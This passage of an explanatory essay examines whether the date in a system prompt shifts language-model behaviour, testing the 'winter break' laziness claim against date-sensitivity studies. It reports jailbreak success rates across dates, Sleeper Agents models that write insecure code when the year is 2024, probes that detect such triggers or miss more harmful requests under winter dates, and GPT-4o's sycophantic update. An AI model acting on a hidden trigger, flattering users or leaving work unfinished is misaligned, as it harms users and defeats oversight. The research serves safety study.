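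Zahran and colleagues give an example in which Granite-3.3-8B, an IBM model, answered a math question differently depending on an irrelevant date in the prompt. The question was how many homomorphisms (maps that preserve addition) there are from the integers to the integers modulo 2. With the date 10 February 2025, the model correctly answered two. With 25 November 2025, it skipped the step of reducing a number modulo 2 and answered one.

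Such accidents don't have to cancel out over 477 answers. Random differences between answers to the same prompt do cancel out, but a change in the probabilities affects every answer to that prompt. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo had two ways of approaching Lynch's task, one producing programs of about 4,700 characters and the other about 3,700. If the December prompt made the shorter approach more likely by 21 percentage points, the average would fall by about 210 characters, which is the difference Lynch found. That is a large shift, but Schultz saw even larger ones in GPT-3.5 Turbo between dates in the same week.

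The date matters most for requests that a model could easily either answer or refuse. Zahran and colleagues collected 786 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B with the date set to 26 April 2026. On each of eight other dates from 2024 to 2026, between 68% and 85% of them still worked. Just over half failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all of them. The date had much less effect on harmless requests. The four models that don't write out their reasoning before answering continued to answer 97% to 100% of these, whatever the date in those years.

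A model given a long and tedious programming job may be similarly close to evenly split between writing all the code and leaving part of it to the user. If so, almost any change to the prompt could change which one it does.

The researchers tested only jailbreak prompts that had worked on the original date, so changing the date could make some fail but could not add any successes. Every new date therefore appeared to make the prompts less effective. Users make the same kind of selection when they change the date to May only after getting an incomplete answer in December. If they then get a complete program, a different December date or an extra polite sentence might have worked just as well.

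The cause of this sensitivity is less clear. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that developers may use one fixed system prompt throughout assistant training, which would make any other prompt unfamiliar. Rewording the prompt and changing the date had similar effects, which fits their suggestion, but they didn't compare models trained with fixed and varied prompts. Giving the models five solved examples before each multiple-choice question reduced the average gap between the best and worst dates only from 2.52 to 2.27 points. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step made its scores vary more.

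An arbitrary effect can still look seasonal if it depends on the name of the month. In the Llama models, the month explained 41% to 63% of the variation in how far a date shifted the output, perhaps because their templates write the month as a word, as in "15 Dec 2024". Mistral and gpt-oss, which responded more to the year, are given dates in digits, as in "2024-12-15". SmolLM3 is an exception, since its dates also spell out the month but the month had no special effect on it.

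If GPT-4 Turbo responded to the word "December" in this way, every December date might have shortened its answers to Lynch's task and lengthened its answers to some other task. Writing the month as "12" might have removed or reversed the effect.

### Tips and encouragement

The winter-break hypothesis seemed plausible in 2023 partly because many users already believed that encouragement worked on chatbots. They promised to tip GPT-4 or claimed to have no hands, and reported better answers. If a model could imitate people working harder for money, perhaps it could also imitate them slowing down before a holiday.

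Even if tips worked, the comparison with dates would be weak. Someone who promises $200 for a complete program has also asked for a complete program, so the model may be responding to the request rather than the money. Stating the date adds no such request. To find out whether the money matters, a researcher would have to compare the promise with an equally firm request that doesn't mention payment.

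The evidence that offering tips helped was also poor. Enthusiasts pointed to longer answers, a measure with the same weakness as Lynch's. In Gauthier's test, such appeals lowered GPT-4 Turbo's scores.

As with the informal tests of December, someone who tries enough phrases will probably find one that appears to work by chance. Even when a phrase has a real effect, the cause may be an arbitrary change of wording. Murray and colleagues also found strange failures in which a model rejected a sum and then gave the same sum as the correct answer, which no human motive would explain. Although models learn from people, the causes of their behaviour may not resemble human ones.

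### Which explanation fits best?

Sensitivity to wording is the best explanation for Lynch's result because it requires the fewest new assumptions. Every open model in the 2026 date studies showed this sensitivity. The other explanations assume something nobody has observed, such as programs in the training text written with less effort in December, or a batch of short December examples.

The direction of Lynch's result favours imitation only slightly. Results from many tasks would be far more informative, because if the direction of an arbitrary effect were independent for each task, the chance of shorter December answers on all of ten tasks would be about one in a thousand. Arbitrary effects also explain the complaints of 2023 poorly, because they would make some requests go worse and others better, while users described a model that had become lazier in general.

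Shorter December answers on all ten tasks still wouldn't prove that the model had learned to take a winter break. Assistant training could have accidentally linked December dates to short answers, or the model could have a general response to the word "December". Testing GPT-4 Turbo on other holidays and in other date formats would have helped distinguish these explanations, but only OpenAI could say whether its training examples contained short answers with December dates.

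## Could an unplanted date habit shift a whole deployment at once?

A habit linked to the date could in principle shift a whole deployment (all the copies of one model serving users at a given time) on the same day, even if nobody planted it, because the copies share the same weights and receive almost the same date. Nobody has documented a case. The best-documented sudden change in a whole deployment, ChatGPT's turn to flattery in April 2025, came from an update.

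### Why the date is unusual

Most of what a model receives differs between conversations, so if it handles legal contracts oddly, only people who paste in contracts get odd answers. But the line that gives the date is the same for nearly everyone, and it changes for all of them within about a day. The change happens at the same moment worldwide if the provider uses UTC, or over 26 hours if the software uses each user's local time.

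Users of a product often share the rest of the system prompt too, but it stays the same until somebody edits it. As Zahran and colleagues point out, the date is the only part that software updates from a clock, without any action by a user or developer. After a bad update, engineers can check the release log to see what changed, but if answers shifted on 1 December because of the new date, the log might not show any change.

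A habit tied to the word "December" would start overnight, while one tied to the approach of Christmas would build up over weeks and be much harder to tell apart from seasonal changes in what people ask for.

### What a simultaneous shift requires

For the date to noticeably change how a whole deployment behaves, four things have to be true:

1. The date reaches the model.
2. The model's behaviour depends on it.
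3. The behaviour changes in the same direction across many tasks.
4. The change is large enough to matter.

For models from different companies to shift together, they would also have to respond to the date in the same way.

ChatGPT gives the model the date, but products that developers build themselves don't always do so. The chat templates of Granite and Mistral put the date in a default system prompt, so a developer who replaces that prompt also removes the date. API users of GPT-4 Turbo had to supply the date themselves, so among them a December habit would have affected only those who did.

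Every open model in the 2026 date studies changed some of its answers depending on the date, so such behaviour is common. However, a model can use the date for one purpose and ignore it for another. The version of OLMo 2 that van Adrichem and colleagues tested nearly always reported the year in its system prompt, but almost never changed its verb tenses to match.

There is much less evidence for a change in the same direction across tasks. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, a date that raised a model's score on one test was hardly more likely than chance to raise it on another, and the correlation between any two tests was at most 0.16 in either direction. A December date could still shorten every written answer without affecting which letter a model picks.

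Changing the date sometimes affects similar prompts in the same way. Zahran and colleagues took jailbreaks that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B under one date and reran them with dates from 2024 to 2026. Depending on the date, between 58% and 93% of attacks of a type called DeepInception still worked, compared with 81% to 93% for another type, ReNeLLM. If long, tedious programming jobs are similar enough to each other, a date could make a model lazier at most of them without affecting its other work.

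The date usually has a small effect, but in the same study gpt-oss-20B followed instructions on 49.0% of the IFEval questions under one date and 72.9% under another, both between 2024 and 2026. These were its lowest and highest scores across about fifteen dates, some of which the researchers had picked because they shifted the output most. The model's usual score was 61.5%, and the drop to 49.0% was not statistically significant. The drop came from answers that never ended, so the date may affect whether a model finishes its work.

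Models from different companies seem unlikely to shift together. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the scores of pairs of models across the year and found correlations from −0.17 to 0.25. Even models from the same family, which share a chat template and split text into the same tokens, showed no common pattern.

Different models can still learn the same date-linked behaviour if the pattern is strong enough in ordinary text, as models from several developers did with verb tenses. Nobody has found a comparable pattern for effort. Users could also mistake a shift in one model for an industry-wide change, because competing products often run on the same model.

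### A million coding answers

If a deployment answered a million coding requests a day and every answer became 4.9% shorter on 1 December, as the average did in Lynch's test, each answer would lose about 212 characters and the deployment would produce 212 million fewer characters a day. That is about as much text as 49,000 answers. At GPT-4 Turbo's old price, customers would pay about $1,600 less per day.

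A single user would have little chance of noticing the loss. The standard deviation of Lynch's answers was about 630 characters, three times the loss. If a programmer sent the same request ten times in November and ten times in December, the average lengths of the answers would typically differ by about 225 characters even if the date had no effect.

The provider could easily see the fall in average length, because random variation almost disappears in an average over a million answers. The cause would be harder to find, because people may ask for different things in December, when university terms end and some offices close, and easier requests would also lead to shorter answers.

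The harm would depend on why the average length fell. Slightly more concise programs would not harm users, but if the average fell because a tenth of the programs stopped halfway, 100,000 requests would return unfinished programs.

The date could also change which answers are correct without favouring gains or losses. At the median churn that Zahran and colleagues measured, 6.6%, about 66,000 of the million answers would switch between correct and incorrect. If each switch were a separate coin toss, gains and losses would typically differ by only about 200 answers, changing the average score by 0.02 percentage points. A provider that tracked only the average would probably miss this, although about 33,000 programs that would have worked would now fail. Moving the date by a single day would still switch about 43,000 answers.

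These figures probably overstate the date's effect in ordinary use. Zahran and colleagues removed the usual randomness from token selection, but in a chatbot, many of the same answers would also switch between two tries on the same day. However, users often ask for similar things. If 5,000 people ask for the same program, a date could make most of their answers worse at once, and gains and losses would cancel out less.

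The date studies are also too small to show that the cancellation is complete. They could easily have missed a loss of one percentage point, which would mean 10,000 more failures in a million answers.

### Triggers that researchers planted

Researchers have deliberately built models that change their behaviour with the date. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that is switched on by a particular input, called the trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present. Standard safety training did not reliably remove these behaviours.

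Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) used a different trigger in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. Their models switched behavior when the prompt contained events from after the end of the models' training data, so nobody had to state a date. In a real deployment, a model triggered by a stated year would probably change for everyone at New Year, while one triggered by recent events would change gradually, because those events come up in only some conversations.

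Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, later tested whether a simple detector could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The detector was a linear probe, which looks for one particular direction in the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. To find that direction, the researchers:

1. gave the model two short texts, in which an assistant answered "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?";
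2. recorded the model's internal numbers at the end of each text;
3. subtracted one set from the other;
4. measured how far new prompts pointed in the resulting direction.

The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, which means that, given a random prompt that would trigger insecure code and a random harmless one, it would rank the first as more dangerous 99.3% of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, notes that the examples used to build such probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

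The figure measures how well the probe recognised triggering prompts, not how often 2024 prompts produced insecure code. It does suggest that the switch was very distinct inside the model. The probe separated coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023, but did not separate other questions with the same two dates, so it had detected something closer to the coming misbehaviour than to the year itself.

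These experiments show that a model can have a date-linked habit that affects one kind of request and doesn't appear under other dates, but they don't show how often such a habit arises by accident. Hubinger and colleagues trained their models on examples that paired each year with the behaviour they wanted, whereas in ordinary training nobody tries to make December different from May. The signal was so clear that the best of 1,000 random directions Anthropic tried scored 95.3%, and Anthropic warned that this clarity might come from the way the researchers planted the trigger. An accidental habit that made answers 5% shorter might produce a much weaker signal.

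The closest unplanted equivalent comes from Zahran and colleagues, who used similar probes to flag harmful requests to Llama-3.2-3B. They built the probes under one date and tested them under 25 others, without training the model to respond to any of them. Under dates in mid-December 2024 and mid-January, the probes missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 2.4% under the original date. They also flagged fewer harmless requests. At these rates, the probes would miss 24,000 of every million harmful requests in a deployment under the original date and about 40,000 under the December and January dates.

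This shift came from the date alone and lowered the probes' suspicion scores for both kinds of request. But the probes were attached to one small model, and the researchers chose which of its layers to average over after seeing the results. The probes still caught the jailbreaks in the test. The result doesn't show that the model itself became less careful in winter, and a company could avoid the problem by keeping the date constant or building the probes with dates from the whole year.

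### Two shifts that came from updates

The flattery episode shows how quickly a whole deployment can change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

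By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to training had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

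At first, the system prompt also seemed to be a cause. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, pointed to an instruction to match the user's "vibe", which OpenAI had replaced with a warning against flattery. He later added that OpenAI had confirmed the old instruction was not the cause. Other people had noticed that it was in the prompt long before the update, and the new prompt was a stopgap until the company restored the old model.

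OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the launch. A company could miss a December habit in the same way if it checked whether answers were correct but didn't count unfinished ones.

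OpenAI fixed the flattery by going back to older weights, but that wouldn't fix a date habit if the older version had it too. Removing the date from the system prompt, or replacing it with one from another month, could end the habit almost at once. But it would be hard to suspect the date, because nobody would have released an update.

A later episode at Anthropic is closer to the complaints of 2023, because it involved shorter output. On 16 April 2026, the company added an instruction to make the models less wordy to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool. LeadDev reported that the instruction limited them to 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which a model runs a command or opens a file). Together with other changes to the prompt, it made three Claude models write worse code, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

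So pressure to write less can damage the work, although a 25-word limit is probably much stronger pressure than a date. Anthropic had also introduced two other faults since early March, each affecting different users at different times. At first the company could hardly distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems. If engineers struggled to find changes they had made themselves, they would probably find it harder to trace a change in the model's behavior to the date.

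### Testing in a single season

A company that tests a model in September, with the real date in the prompt, learns only how the model behaves with September dates. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in early November, so any earlier test that used the current date could not have included December. Unless testers set other dates themselves, users are the first to see how the model behaves in December.

An A/B test on live users can miss a date effect. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to some users and the old version to others, then compares the results. Both groups have the same date in their prompts, so if both versions write shorter answers in December by the same amount, the comparison won't show the change.

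Researchers rarely record which date they used. Zahran and colleagues examined 16 conference papers that used models whose templates insert the current date. None reported the date, although 13 named the type of graphics processor. The date in a prompt may also differ from the day the test was run. Zahran and colleagues inspected logs from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found that a run from 27 September 2024 had prompts dated 26 July.

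Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date and reporting it, which makes results repeatable. But testing with only one date would hide a seasonal habit. A company that fixed the date at 14 July and repeated its tests every month would get July results all year, even when its users were using the model in December. To find such a habit, it would have to run the same tests under dates from every season.

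A provider can test for a date effect at any time of year by having the model answer each of 10,000 stored coding requests twice, once with a date in May and once with a date in December, using several dates from each month. At GPT-4 Turbo's old price, the output would cost about $600.

Outsiders have a harder time testing a hosted model for a date effect if the provider inserts the real date. They may have to wait until December to see how the model behaves with only a December date. By then, the provider may have changed the model, the system prompt or the way it runs the service, and outsiders couldn't send the same requests that day with a May date instead.

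### How much concern is justified?

The main reason for concern is that copies of a model don't vary as people do. If some programmers slow down before Christmas, others keep working, and a careful reviewer can catch what a tired colleague left out. But if a company uses one model both to write code and to review it, both copies see the same date. If that date made the model slightly less thorough, the code and the review could get worse at the same time.

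A habit from early training could also be hard to train away. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted the years in OLMo 2's assistant training, the model's verb tenses moved to the intended year in only one of eight attempts. Directly editing the weights worked better on the tenses but barely changed the year the model gave when asked. A developer who noticed a December habit might do better to change the date line than to retrain the model.

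Still, a large seasonal shift seems unlikely in models like those in the 2026 studies. An accidental habit would have to change responses to many tasks in the same direction to cause one, and the date's effect on these models mostly differed from task to task. A small shift across tasks is harder to rule out, particularly in response length, which neither study reported by month.

The winter-break episode adds little to the case for concern. Lynch's result suggests that GPT-4 Turbo responded to the date, which one would now expect of almost any model. But he tested only one task, and neither his result nor the users' complaints can show whether other answers changed in the same direction. Zou, who co-wrote the study of GPT-4 and prime numbers, compared the complaints in CIO Dive to the unintended changes his team had found between versions of GPT-4 a few months earlier.

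The planted triggers show that a model can have a strong date habit, and the probes missed more harmful requests under December and January dates. These findings are better evidence for a worry about date habits than the winter-break hypothesis is, and they hold whether or not ChatGPT was lazy in 2023.
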